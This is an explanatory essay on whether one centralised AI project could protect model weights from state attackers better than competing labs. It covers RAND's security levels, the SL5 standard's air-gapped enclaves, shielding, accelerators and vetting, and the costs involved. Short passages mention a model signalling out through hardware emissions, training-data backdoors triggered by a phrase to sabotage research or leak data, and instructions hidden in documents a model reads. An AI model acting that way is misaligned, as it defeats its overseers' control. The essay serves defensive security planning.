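# Whether one AI project can be secured better than many competing labs

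## What has to be protected, from whom, and the case for a single project

A few competing companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and each guards its own. Security officials and researchers fear that a foreign state or a criminal group will steal one of these models. Some people therefore favour a single project, in which one organisation would do all of a country's or alliance's frontier development (work at or near the current best). Supporters expect such a project to protect its models better than competing labs can. Critics reply that it would draw heavier attacks, and that a government could protect several labs just as well as one.

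### Model weights

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that specifies how to combine them. During training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Anyone with the finished file and suitable hardware can run the model.

The standard study of how to protect that file comes from RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation with a long history in US national security. RAND concentrated on weights because the computing power, data and improvements in method that make a model expensive all go into them. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who takes the weights avoids those costs and needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture,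 which is the model's structure before training begins. RAND estimated that the computing power costs less than half a cent for about 750 words of text. Many people inside a lab know the architecture, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

A stolen model is an exact copy, so on the day of the theft it is as capable as the developer's version. For some purposes it is more useful, because the thief can run it without the developer's filters and monitoring.

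Theft of this kind is also hard to undo. The owner still has the original, so nothing is visibly missing, and the thief can make more copies and pass them on. RAND knew of one or perhaps two leading models that had already leaked and could not be recovered. It cited two models that appeared online, one from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

In an April 2026 incident at Anthropic, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for sending requests to a model over a network. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors never reached the model's weights, according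 to a security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). If they had copied the weights, they could have kept running the model after the key was cancelled.

Labs have other secrets, chiefly their algorithmic insights, meaning the knowledge of how to build and train a model. RAND left these out of its study, partly because they are much harder to protect. They are held in people's heads as well as in code and documents, so a lab could guard its weights perfectly and still lose its methods when one researcher leaves. Weights are easier to protect because those of a frontier model run to terabytes, and moving them takes time and network capacity that defenders can monitor and restrict. Most staff can also do their jobs through interfaces that let them use the model without access to its weights.

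### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined five security levels to match five categories of attacking operation, ranked by resources and skill. Each category can do everything the weaker ones can. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six national security officials who specialise in information security. They listed 38 methods of attack, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-in, and had experts rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each method was for each category. As a rule, a defence first appears at the lowest level whose attacker could feasibly use the method it counters.

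| Level | Attacker that a system at this level should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (people with legitimate access who steal, leak or sabotage) |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states; at this level success is only plausible |

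The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most for the argument about a single project, because it adds states to the attackers a lab must defend against. Eight of the 38 methods are probably out of reach for the three weaker categories but feasible for at least one of the two state-level ones. RAND noted that the US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and that the director of the FBI had implied that China employs more than 175,000 hackers. States also reuse the tools and access they build, so an estimate of what an outsider would pay to break into one lab from scratch overstates the cost for a state that already owns the tools.

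There is less evidence behind SL4 and SL5 than behind the lower levels. RAND's experts agreed much more closely about what the three weaker categories of attacker can do than about what state operations can do. Several experts with national security backgrounds said that the vast majority of the most heavily resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and RAND warned that its assessments might well understate the threat as a result. SL4 and SL5 are best read as expert judgement about adversaries who hide their methods, and no lab can test itself against these adversaries as it can against ordinary criminals.

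### Where the leading labs stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews that placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, who once worked on the White House National Security Council and has since examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither had fully reached SL3. Anthropic disputed the characterisation and said that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

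The complaint about precision is fair, since an outsider can miss both existing controls and security holes. But the dispute is about exactly where the two companies fall around SL3, and Anthropic had already conceded the larger point, that it could not reliably stop a determined state.

Anthropic made this concession in the risk report it published on 14 August 2026. The company grades its protections on its own scale, the AI Safety Levels (ASL), which resembles RAND's in name only. It introduced the ASL-3 measures with the model Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes them as a way to make catastrophic misuse harder and to keep weights out of the wrong hands. According to ai.rud.is, the August report lists cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies as the attackers that ASL-3 security should stop. It excludes sophisticated insiders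 and state attackers who chain together novel "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the bar of stopping those two groups.

Anthropic had widened its exclusion of insiders over time. Until May 2025, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safeguards to its models' abilities, explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). A revised footnote then excluded all sophisticated insiders and any state-compromised insider. Since RAND's SL3 attackers include disgruntled employees and other insiders, the wider exclusion may account for part of the gap between Anthropic's position and a full SL3.

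Anthropic also expects the task to get harder, for three reasons that ai.rud.is considers plausible and not specific to Anthropic. New computing capacity keeps coming online at providers whose security varies in maturity, which gives attackers more systems, sites, suppliers and people through which to get in. Models are improving faster than defences, and attackers can use models too. And as labs close other routes to a model's abilities, such as by verifying customers more strictly, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

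People disagree about why the labs have stopped near SL3, and the answer affects whether a single project would help. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the labs could do much more and that government should require it. If she is right, the remedy is regulation, and the number of labs doesn't matter. Rosen put more weight on the drawbacks of tighter security. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen would have the companies isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of suppliers and restrict what employees can reach, all of which could slow their research. Rosen also wants government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise, which no company can simply buy.

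Anthropic's own statements give mixed evidence on whether a company can secure its AI alone. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, from February 2026, Anthropic recalled its hope of working with governments on safeguards that are "difficult for one company to achieve alone". In May, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, that it doubted whether isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototype isolated environments to measure how much they reduced productivity, and it planned to run models in such environments in the near future. That this doubt softened within five months suggests that at least some of what looks like inability is a lack of willingness and effort.

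### The two claims for a single project

Supporters of a single project make two separate security claims, and either could be true without the other.

The affordability claim is that one project can pay for protection that many labs cannot. It depends on fixed costs, which an organisation pays once whatever its size. Suppose that protection against a state costs any organisation a fixed sum F, and that five equal labs can spend 3F on security between them. Each has 0.6F, which is too little. If they merged, they would pay F once and have 2F left. If the cost instead rises in proportion to staff, buildings and chips, merging would barely reduce the total.

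According to the weakest-lab claim, the least protected of several labs sets the real level of security for all of them. Where the labs' models are about equally useful to a thief, the thief can choose the easiest target, and the protection of the whole field equals the lowest level that any lab has reached:

field security = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the security levels of the n labs. If four labs are at SL4 and a fifth is at SL2, a thief only has to defeat SL2 security. Adding a lab can lower this minimum but never raise it. Economists call this kind of shared benefit a weakest-link good. The formula fails if the poorly protected lab has nothing worth stealing. A merged project would also have weak links, because a large organisation contains many of its own. Anthropic applies the same principle within a single company, writing that "security is fundamentally about the strength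 of the weakest link" and that it must therefore get many small things right.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known security case for a government project in the essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner argued that labs at the time were nowhere near able to resist Chinese espionage and were exposing their algorithmic insights as well as their future weights. In Aschenbrenner's view, private companies could not close the gap alone, whereas government knows how state attackers work and can vet staff intensively, prosecute people who leak and put guards around a site. Aschenbrenner expected these needs, among others, to lead the United States to a national project that would absorb the labs' efforts. Most of the argument concerns what a government can provide, and the claim that it can provide this to only one organisation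 needs separate support.

### Forethought's weighing of the argument

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson considered the question in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note that also covers racing between developers and the concentration of power. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Hadshar and Davidson use "centralising" to mean either merging the existing projects or shutting down all but the leading one.

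Hadshar and Davidson argue that, all else being equal, centralising AI development would make security stronger. A single project would have a smaller attack surface, because several projects run more security systems, any of which could fail, and may hold more separate models between them. It would also have more money for security than any one of the labs it replaced. Because it would probably work closely with the US government, it could draw on the highest level of government protection.

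Hadshar and Davidson then give reasons to doubt that all else would be equal. A single project might provoke more serious attacks, and might provoke them earlier, leaving less time to build defences. Separate labs could also become more secure. The US government has its own reasons to keep models away from China, so it might supply strong security to several companies, or set a very high standard and leave them to meet it. Hadshar and Davidson think the profits at stake would push companies to comply. Technical advances might also make strong protection affordable for each lab.

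Their last doubt is about size. The number of security systems grows with the number of projects, but the number of people and buildings grows with the total amount of work. A project that grew well beyond the combined size of the labs it replaced could therefore give attackers more ways in than those labs did together. A merger that only pooled existing staff and sites would not have this effect.

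Forethought concludes that a single project's weights would be harder to steal, that the motive to steal them would be stronger, and that nobody can yet say which effect is larger. Hadshar and Davidson present the note as rough work and attach no probabilities to either effect. They expect the balance to depend on the attacker. Higher barriers shut out weaker attackers, but China has the skill to get past many barriers and, in a race for AGI, the strongest reason to try. Centralising is therefore more likely to stop dangerous models from spreading to many actors than to stop China from stealing one. They tentatively think centralisation would be bad overall, mainly because it would concentrate power.

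One commenter on the note rejected the hope expressed there that government could secure several labs to a high standard, arguing that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them and that each additional project adds people who might leak what they know. The objection has some force even against a strict government mandate, since labs can comply with the same rule unevenly. Another reader objected that Hadshar and Davidson compare one project with several at the same date, although the danger of a theft depends on how capable the stolen model is. If pooled computing power brought a single project to a dangerous level of capability sooner, that project would have less time to prepare its defences than slower, separate labs would have before reaching the same level.

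## What protection against a state attacker consists of

A lab's preparation time depends on which defences it has to build, some of which take years. The most detailed public plan for resisting a top-priority state operation comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025 that draws on about 100 security specialists from frontier labs, government and data-centre companies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) turns RAND's highest security level into requirements for networks, buildings, chips, staff and suppliers. The standard is voluntary and still at version 0.1. It adds to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, and covers only measures that need long preparation, so a lab would also need many better-known controls.

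Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with about 1,000 people, expertise years ahead of anything public, several years to work and up to $1 billion to spend. They mainly consider defending a lab whose models are close to doing all of its AI research. They argue that at that stage, more of the models' value comes from research inside the lab and less from sales to customers. The design depends on this assumption because its network has no outside connections and so cannot serve the public.

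### The network and the enclaves inside it

The lab develops, trains and internally uses its protected models on what the standard calls the SL5 Network, which is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any outside network. The network can join several sites, such as a data centre and an office in San Francisco, over encrypted links that each pass through two encryption devices from different makers. An attacker cannot reach the network from the internet, and a stolen password is useless to someone outside the building. An air gap does not stop an employee from carrying data out or the lab from bringing in a corrupted chip or file.

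This network contains smaller ones called Weight Enclaves. An enclave holds only the machines that must read the weights directly to train a model, run it, fine-tune it (train it further for some purpose) or study its internal workings. Each enclave is in a single building. Its machines run only software that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed, so a machine can check that approved people released exactly this code. An intruder who has reached the wider network therefore cannot simply start a program that copies the weights.

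The enclave slows researchers down because the standard bans interactive coding there. They can't type a line, look at the result and try another, since every change must be tested and signed first. This would most affect people who study a model's internal workings, who often work by quick trial and error on the weights themselves. The rules are looser in the rest of the SL5 Network, where AI models can write experiments and run them on confined machines without full human review.

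Hardware at the enclave's boundary also caps the rate at which data can leave. The cap relies on the size of the weights. If a model occupies S bytes and the link carries r bits per second, copying the model out takes

t = 8S / r seconds,

because a byte is eight bits. For a model of one terabyte (10¹² bytes), the times are:

| Outbound limit | Time for one terabyte to leave |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2 hours 13 minutes |
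| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years |

These times assume that the thief uses the whole link. A thief who used only a tenth of it to avoid notice would need ten times as long, but compressing the weights would shorten the transfer. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 would cut the file to a quarter of its size and the 93 days to 23, usually with some loss of model quality.

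A hardware cap holds even if the attacker controls every program in the enclave and nobody has noticed. But it only delays the attacker, and a slow enough leak still succeeds if it goes unnoticed for long enough. Thiergart and colleagues therefore add traffic monitoring and regular tests in which the lab tries to get data out. They leave each lab to set the limit according to the size of its models and the attackers it expects.

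A cap also works only if the lab's legitimate output is much smaller than the model. If a public chatbot sends its users one terabyte of text a day, the cap must be at least 93 megabits per second, and a thief using a hundredth of that could take the model in 100 days. Internal research needs less bandwidth. A lab can reduce the flow further by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or by letting the model send out only a plan that less capable models outside the enclave carry out. In a talk ten months before the standard appeared, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) called it an open question whether a lab could keep running models for users at SL5 at all.

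Limits of this kind can be added to a lab that is already operating. Anthropic had preliminary ones by May 2025 and called them more experimental than its other controls. To set them, the company had to work out what data was leaving its systems, and this also helped it detect intrusions. It expected to tighten the limits over time until a thief would struggle to finish a theft before being caught, and saw them as preparation for air-gapped networks if those became necessary. The enclaves have to be planned earlier because they determine which machines go in which building.

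Training across several sites is the biggest unsolved problem in the network design. The standard forbids direct network links between enclaves, so anything above the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Data centres that train one model together must keep exchanging updates to its weights, and an update can be as large as the model. A daily courier with a one-terabyte drive carries as much data as a 93-megabit link, far more than a one-megabit cap would allow, but is useless for training methods that exchange updates every few seconds. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that several sites could run reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and combine their results once a day by courier, but they accept that training across sites may prove infeasible. The rule against direct links might be relaxed if someone could show that long-distance encrypted links hold up against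 a state, but they do not know whether this is possible. Until then, a lab whose chips are spread over several regions would have to train its protected models in one place or invent new methods.

### Rooms and shielding

Every machine and desk on the SL5 Network must be in a Red Zone. This is a room built to ICD 705, the directive for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle especially sensitive secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, even where pipes and cables pass through, and muffle conversations inside. There are no windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocked doors, which stops anyone from following an employee in. Motion sensors cover the inside, and guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is out in the open, or 15 if it is locked away. These measures are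 meant to stop burglars, eavesdroppers and people using someone else's badge.

Electronic equipment gives off faint radio waves, and its power consumption varies with the work it does, so a spy with good instruments can sometimes reconstruct data from outside the building. Countermeasures are called TEMPEST. The Red Zone has radio shielding and its own power conditioning, which hides the variations from anyone measuring the supply line. Racks that process protected models get a second shield, which must weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. Besides spies, Thiergart and colleagues consider the possibility that an advanced model might send messages out by varying its hardware's emissions. Whether racks need the full 100 decibels is still an open question.

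Cables that carry enclave traffic out of a Red Zone must also run through hardened conduits with alarms, even if the traffic is encrypted. US rules for rooms that handle secret information require this only for unencrypted traffic.

Under these measures, staff would work in windowless offices without mobile phones, wireless headsets or video calls, and could not work from home on anything protected. Large data centres are often far from cities, and Thiergart thought it would be extremely hard to get frontier engineers to move to the desert. The standard therefore allows Red Zone offices in cities, linked to the distant data centre, so that engineers would not have to move.

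The standard calls for designing the shielding into the construction as far as practicable, and Thiergart and colleagues say that a lab cannot retrofit such facilities at short notice. According to a proposal published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a state's top-priority operations. IFP wants the government to check which existing sites could be converted, and then to build small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train new ones. Builders could test the design at these sites before committing to a full data centre. The pilots could also house a model found after training to be too dangerous to leave where it was.

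One weakness of doing this privately is that the company's chief security officer or site manager approves a secret room under the standard, whereas a government would send its own inspectors. Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

### Accelerators

AI accelerators are the chips used to train and run models. An ordinary computer, called the host, sends them data and instructions. Unless the chip has special protection, an attacker who takes over the host can read the model's weights from the chip's memory. Host software is large and has many flaws, so the standard treats the host as something an attacker may already control.

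Protected data would arrive at the accelerator encrypted. The accelerator would block the host's access to the relevant memory, then decrypt the data and compute with it. It would encrypt the result before restoring the host's access. Data moving between accelerators would also be encrypted, to protect it from anyone who taps the cables inside a data centre. Each chip would carry a secret key from the factory, which it could use to prove its identity and show which software it started with. Other machines would check this proof, called attestation, before sending the chip anything.

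Even so, the weights have to be unencrypted inside the chip while it computes, and someone with physical access could try to read them there. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want tamper protection around the processing cores and the memory. A chip that detects tampering might erase the secrets it holds.

Even if each of the many small operations in a training run is signed, an attacker who controls the host could run them in an order that leaks the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack, and existing chips have no defence against it. The accelerator could be designed to accept operations only in an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024. Alternatively, the lab could merge small operations into larger blocks and verify that no combination of the blocks leaks anything. It could do the merging without the chip maker's help, but its software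 would become more complicated. Neither remedy is known to be practical for everyday training and research, and both would slow researchers who want to try a new low-level operation, because the lab would have to verify and sign it first.

The chips' security features depend more on early decisions than any other part of the standard. Chip designers must include them before tapeout, when the finished design is sent to be manufactured, and developing them takes years. A lab that waits until the chips are on sale can only choose among existing features. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking still rely on the host's processor, and the makers of commercial chips do not claim that their chips resist physical attack. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter article by elsiejang1, reported that Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing, which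 protects data while a chip processes it, and that Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA. A company that uses several types of chip needs the missing features in every type that handles its protected models, or must keep those models off the types that lack them. Thiergart and colleagues consider it uncertain whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

### Staff

Technical barriers do little against an employee with authorized access. The standard assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on how closely the job involves protected models and critical systems. Each level includes the obligations of the level below it.

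| Level | Checks | Obligations added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Detailed background questionnaire | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | The same | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the employee and referees | Giving notice of travel, accepting two-person approval |
| SenL-5 | The same | Special rules for custodians of weights, restrictions after leaving |

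The questionnaire is modelled on the form that the US government uses for security clearances, but a company can check the answers only against sources open to private employers. Screening repeats every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 at SenL-5, and monitoring is more intensive at higher levels. These checks should catch people with obvious foreign ties or money troubles, and may deter others. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that the checks are enough against a state, and say that labs may need vetting help that only a government can give.

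Because vetting will miss some people, the standard adds a two-person rule. Two people must approve any sensitive operation on protected models, and if the operation involves weights, at least one of them must be a SenL-5 custodian. The lab can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person holds all of it. In Red Zones, two authorised people must be present at all times.

A rough calculation shows how much the two-person rule helps. Suppose a lab has 50 custodians and each has a 1% chance of secretly working for a foreign state, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. The chance that at least two do is about 9%, and those two would still have to be on duty together, which the lab can make less likely by rotating the pairs. The independence assumption makes the rule look more effective than it is, because a spy service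 that has recruited one custodian can use that person to help find a second.

Two-person approval is fairly easy to add to a working lab, since staff only have to wait briefly for it. By May 2025, Anthropic required anyone who wanted access to weights to present a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's consent, and the access expired automatically. Requiring two people to be present in the rooms is much more burdensome. Only staff vetted to SenL-5, the highest level, may be in a Red Zone without an escort, yet every desk on the SL5 Network is in a Red Zone. A lab would have to vet most of its researchers to that level or assign custodians to sit with them. If one custodian could watch five people, 500 researchers would need 100 custodians who did little else. The standard does not explain how a large research team would work under this rule, and later versions will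 probably have to relax it or define the zones more finely.

Vetting needs an organisation of investigators, interviewers and employment lawyers, which a lab cannot assemble in a few weeks. Thiergart considered US government clearances too slow for the AI industry. A very large share of the labs' technical staff are not US citizens, and some hold posts that nobody else could fill. The standard has no settled way to screen foreign staff to an equivalent level. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also restrict the monitoring that the standard calls for.

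Staff rules matter even more for algorithmic insights, because the bandwidth cap doesn't protect them. At one megabit per second, ten kilobytes of code can be copied out in less than a tenth of a second. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at RAND, 2026) lists 44 ways to steal such knowledge and notes that some of it can be passed on in a brief conversation or read off a screen. Its central defence is compartmentalisation, which limits each person to what their job requires so that few people or systems hold a complete insight. To resist capable states, labs might also need isolated buildings and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures would take years to prepare.

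Thiergart warned that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of US insider programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. If both judgements are right, a lab might be able to protect its weights from a state and still work at a competitive pace, but protecting its methods as well would slow it down considerably. Thiergart and colleagues include research and software among the assets that SL5 should protect, but most of their stronger technical measures are designed for weights.

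### Suppliers and incoming data

An attacker who alters a chip in the factory can install a backdoor that bypasses every other defence. Under the standard, labs therefore keep an inventory of suppliers, assess them continuously and pass security requirements down to subcontractors. Before using critical hardware, they inspect it with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. They also test a sample of accelerators to confirm, for example, that the host cannot read protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned code. Researchers would notice little of this beyond slower deliveries and a narrower choice of equipment. Inspections can begin at any time, but replacing a suspect supplier may take years. Thiergart thought there was no time to move the whole supply chain to the United States and that other safeguards would have to compensate.

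Thiergart and colleagues treat data as another supply that an attacker can corrupt. An attacker could plant text on the web so that a model trained on it behaves normally until a certain phrase appears, then sabotages research or leaks information. Attackers can also hide harmful instructions in code or documents that a finished model reads. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require all outside data to be held in a staging area, physically separate from internal systems, while automated detectors examine it. Flagged data is quarantined, and people review all of it or a sample.

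Researchers face this wait daily because the air gap prevents them from downloading a new dataset, software library or scientific paper until it clears screening. False alarms add to the delay. A lab can build the staging area now, but nobody yet has a reliable detector to use in it. Thiergart and colleagues say that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and that breakthroughs are needed. There is also too much data for people to screen by reading it. RAND cited a rumour that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on more than ten terabytes of data. If that were all text, one person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need over 12,000 years to finish. Labs can record which version of the detector checked each item and rescan old data when detection improves, although a model may have learned from that data by then.

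### Preparing before the need is certain

The Task Force wants a lab to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to choose SL5 and have it running within six months. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives three to six months. The Task Force does not ask labs to work under all these restrictions now, so researchers could keep working at their present speed until a model became dangerous enough to justify slowing down. The plan works only if the rooms, suitable chips and vetted staff are ready beforehand, so a lab would have to pay for much of the protection before knowing whether it would use it.

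The timetable is tight even on the Task Force's own assumptions. Thiergart and colleagues designed the standard for a time when AI research is automated, and they cite OpenAI's expectation of automated AI researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, without a change of course, AI research will probably be automated before any lab reaches SL5. Thiergart estimated in 2025 that the effort was already about three years late. The team is now building mock SL5 data centres with frontier labs, according to MATS, a research training programme in which Thiergart mentors. These prototypes can show how much the rooms and network rules slow people down, but they cannot speed up the arrival of a chip maker's next design. A lab that had to implement SL5 with today's accelerators would rely on walls, guards and the two-person rule to keep attackers physically away from the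 chips, whose built-in protections are not yet sufficient.

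## Which security costs are paid once and which grow with size

The claim that one project can better afford security against state attackers depends on how much of the cost is fixed for each organisation. Merging five labs would replace five teams that investigate suspicious behaviour by staff with one. But if the project kept all the labs' buildings, it would have just as many to guard.

### Four kinds of cost

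The SL5 requirements of Thiergart and colleagues fall into four groups, according to what makes the cost rise.

| Cost rises with the number of | Examples | Effect of merging five labs |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | Insider-threat team, custom-built software | Five bills become one |
| Sites | Shielded rooms, mantraps, alarms, guards | None unless sites close |
| People | Vetting, monitoring, escorts | None unless staff leave |
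| Chips | Shielded racks, encryption between chips | None unless the project uses fewer chips |

An insider-threat team includes specialists in information security, vetting, law, human resources and physical security, and can have someone's access suspended when warning signs appear. A lab of 500 people needs such a team as much as a lab of 5,000, although the larger lab's team will handle more cases. Similarly, a lab that cannot trust a commercial software component may write its own version, and must then maintain the code and its tests. The effort depends on the component and hardly at all on how many machines run it.

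A merged project would not get even these savings immediately. Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (IFP, 2025) that a leading lab's code can run to billions of lines. Five merged labs would start with five sets of software and have to secure all of them until everyone had moved to one.

Labs already share the fixed cost of chip design, because a chip maker designs a secure accelerator once and sells it to every lab. Merging the labs would save only the separate work each does to negotiate with the chip maker and check the chips. Checking is cheap for a large buyer. If 1% of the chips in a delivery are faulty, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one, whether the delivery contains 10,000 chips or a million. Sabotage of a few chips is harder to find this way. If a spy agency altered ten chips out of 100,000, the lab would have to test about 26,000 for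 the same chance of finding one.

Larger sites can be cheaper to protect for their size. A square building with four times the floor area has only twice the length of outer wall, and one guard force can cover a whole campus. The shielding needed for the floor and ceiling still grows in proportion to their area. A company can build fewer, larger sites without merging with its rivals, and some companies are already very large. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that Google alone holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power.

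### A model of the saving

Let F be the fixed cost that each organisation pays and V the combined cost of everything that grows with sites, people and chips. Then n labs together pay

total cost = nF + V.

If n labs each pay a fixed security cost F, and their costs that grow with size total V, together they pay nF + V. A single project doing the same work pays F + V, so merging saves (n − 1)F, regardless of V.

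Suppose each organization pays a fixed cost, F, of $5 billion, and the costs that grow with size, V, total $20 billion, both spread over several years. One project would pay $25 billion, and five labs would pay $45 billion between them. V might consist of $8 billion for ten sites, $2 billion for 10,000 staff and $10 billion for protecting the chips. A merged project could reduce V by closing sites, but only if the remaining ones had enough space and electricity for the chips.

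Labs can also save by sharing research. If an amount S of the fixed cost is research that every lab can use, someone has to pay for it only once:

total cost = S + n(F − S) + V.

If S is $4 billion of the $5 billion, the five labs together pay $4 billion + $5 billion + $20 billion = $29 billion. Without merging, they save $16 billion of the $20 billion that a merger would have saved. The table shows, in billions of dollars, how the result changes with the size of the fixed cost.

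| F | V | One project | Five labs, nothing shared | Five labs, 80% of F shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 25 | 29 | 25.8 |
| 5 | 20 | 25 | 45 | 29 |
| 10 | 15 | 25 | 65 | 33 |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why supporters of a single project need to establish that F is large compared with V and that labs cannot share most of F.

Fixed costs are hardest on small labs. With F at $5 billion, V at $20 billion and nothing shared, a lab that does half of all the work pays 5 + 10 = $15 billion. A lab that does a twentieth of the work pays 5 + 1 = $6 billion, which is 40% as much as the larger lab pays for ten times the work. A small lab may therefore be unable to afford protection that the largest labs can, which matters if the small lab's model is also dangerous.

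### How much of the fixed cost labs can share

One group can do some of the most cost-effective security work for every lab. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank possible work on AI security. The three most cost-effective items were all of this kind: a public library of trusted tools and guidance, specifications for top-tier "red-teaming" (hiring people to attack a system to find its weaknesses), and playbooks for responding to incidents.

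But none of those three made the experts' top ten for importance. That list includes a tamper-proof hardware module for weights and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system cannot do certain things. Researchers would design the module only once, but labs would have to buy and install enough for all their protected machines. The rankings are also opinions about cost, not measurements. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming, and disclosed that it could profit from the recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

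Under Nevo's proposal, the government would pay for much of the research. US agencies would develop ways to find flaws in the labs' software, rewrite insecure parts and make chips resistant to tampering. The results could go to every lab, but each lab would still have to apply them to its own systems and persuade its staff to work differently itself.

Sharing may also produce better software. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a 2025 post by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that people find flaws in software by using it. A tool that one lab writes for itself therefore tends to have more undiscovered flaws than a popular public one. The lab also has to hire engineers to write it, any of whom could deliberately insert a flaw.

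### Published estimates

Nevo put the cost of full-scale SL5 facilities at "tens of billions", without saying how much would go on security. Some of it would probably buy things any data centre needs. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an ordinary 100-megawatt data centre, which is no longer large enough to train a frontier model, is worth about $10 billion over its life. The extra cost of security could therefore be well below Nevo's total. Only part of that extra cost would be fixed, because each new site would need its own walls, guards and racks.

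RAND's more recent *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 facilities that run finished models but do not train new ones. They would use data diodes, which let data through in only one direction, and formal verification for the most critical parts. RAND thinks they can be built today with proven technology. Much of the expense is careful design, which several labs could share. But the software is fixed and few people may enter, so a lab could not do its everyday research there. RAND recommends these centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

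The cost of protecting computation is uncertain. NVIDIA reported "minimal performance overheads" when it tested confidential computing on its own chips with the language model Qwen 3.5, but it sells those chips, and they fall short of SL5. Creative Strategies' *Confidential AI* tentatively estimates that regulated customers pay 20% to 30% more for confidential computing. The analyst firm was still checking this estimate against actual prices, which depend on what customers will pay as well as what the protection costs.

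Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the largest US technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. If security added 1% to that, it would cost $6.7 billion, and at 20% it would cost $134 billion. Labs would not need to protect all of this hardware, and they can protect some secrets at lower levels than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a lab that protects its weights at level 4 and its algorithmic insights at level 2. Even so, these figures suggest that V could easily be larger than F, in which case merging would save a smaller share of the total.

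### Whether larger labs pay less for each unit

In the model, the cost of protecting each person, site or chip stays the same as an organisation grows. If that cost falls with size, a single project would save more than (n − 1)F. For example, a large project might negotiate lower prices for racks or keep its vetting staff busier. The most direct test would be to compare one lab's itemised security budgets before and after it grew.

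Costs can also rise with scale. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation (a US think tank), warns that monitoring methods that work in ordinary company networks may be infeasible at the data rates of AI clusters. A very large project might have to develop new methods where a smaller organisation could buy existing ones.

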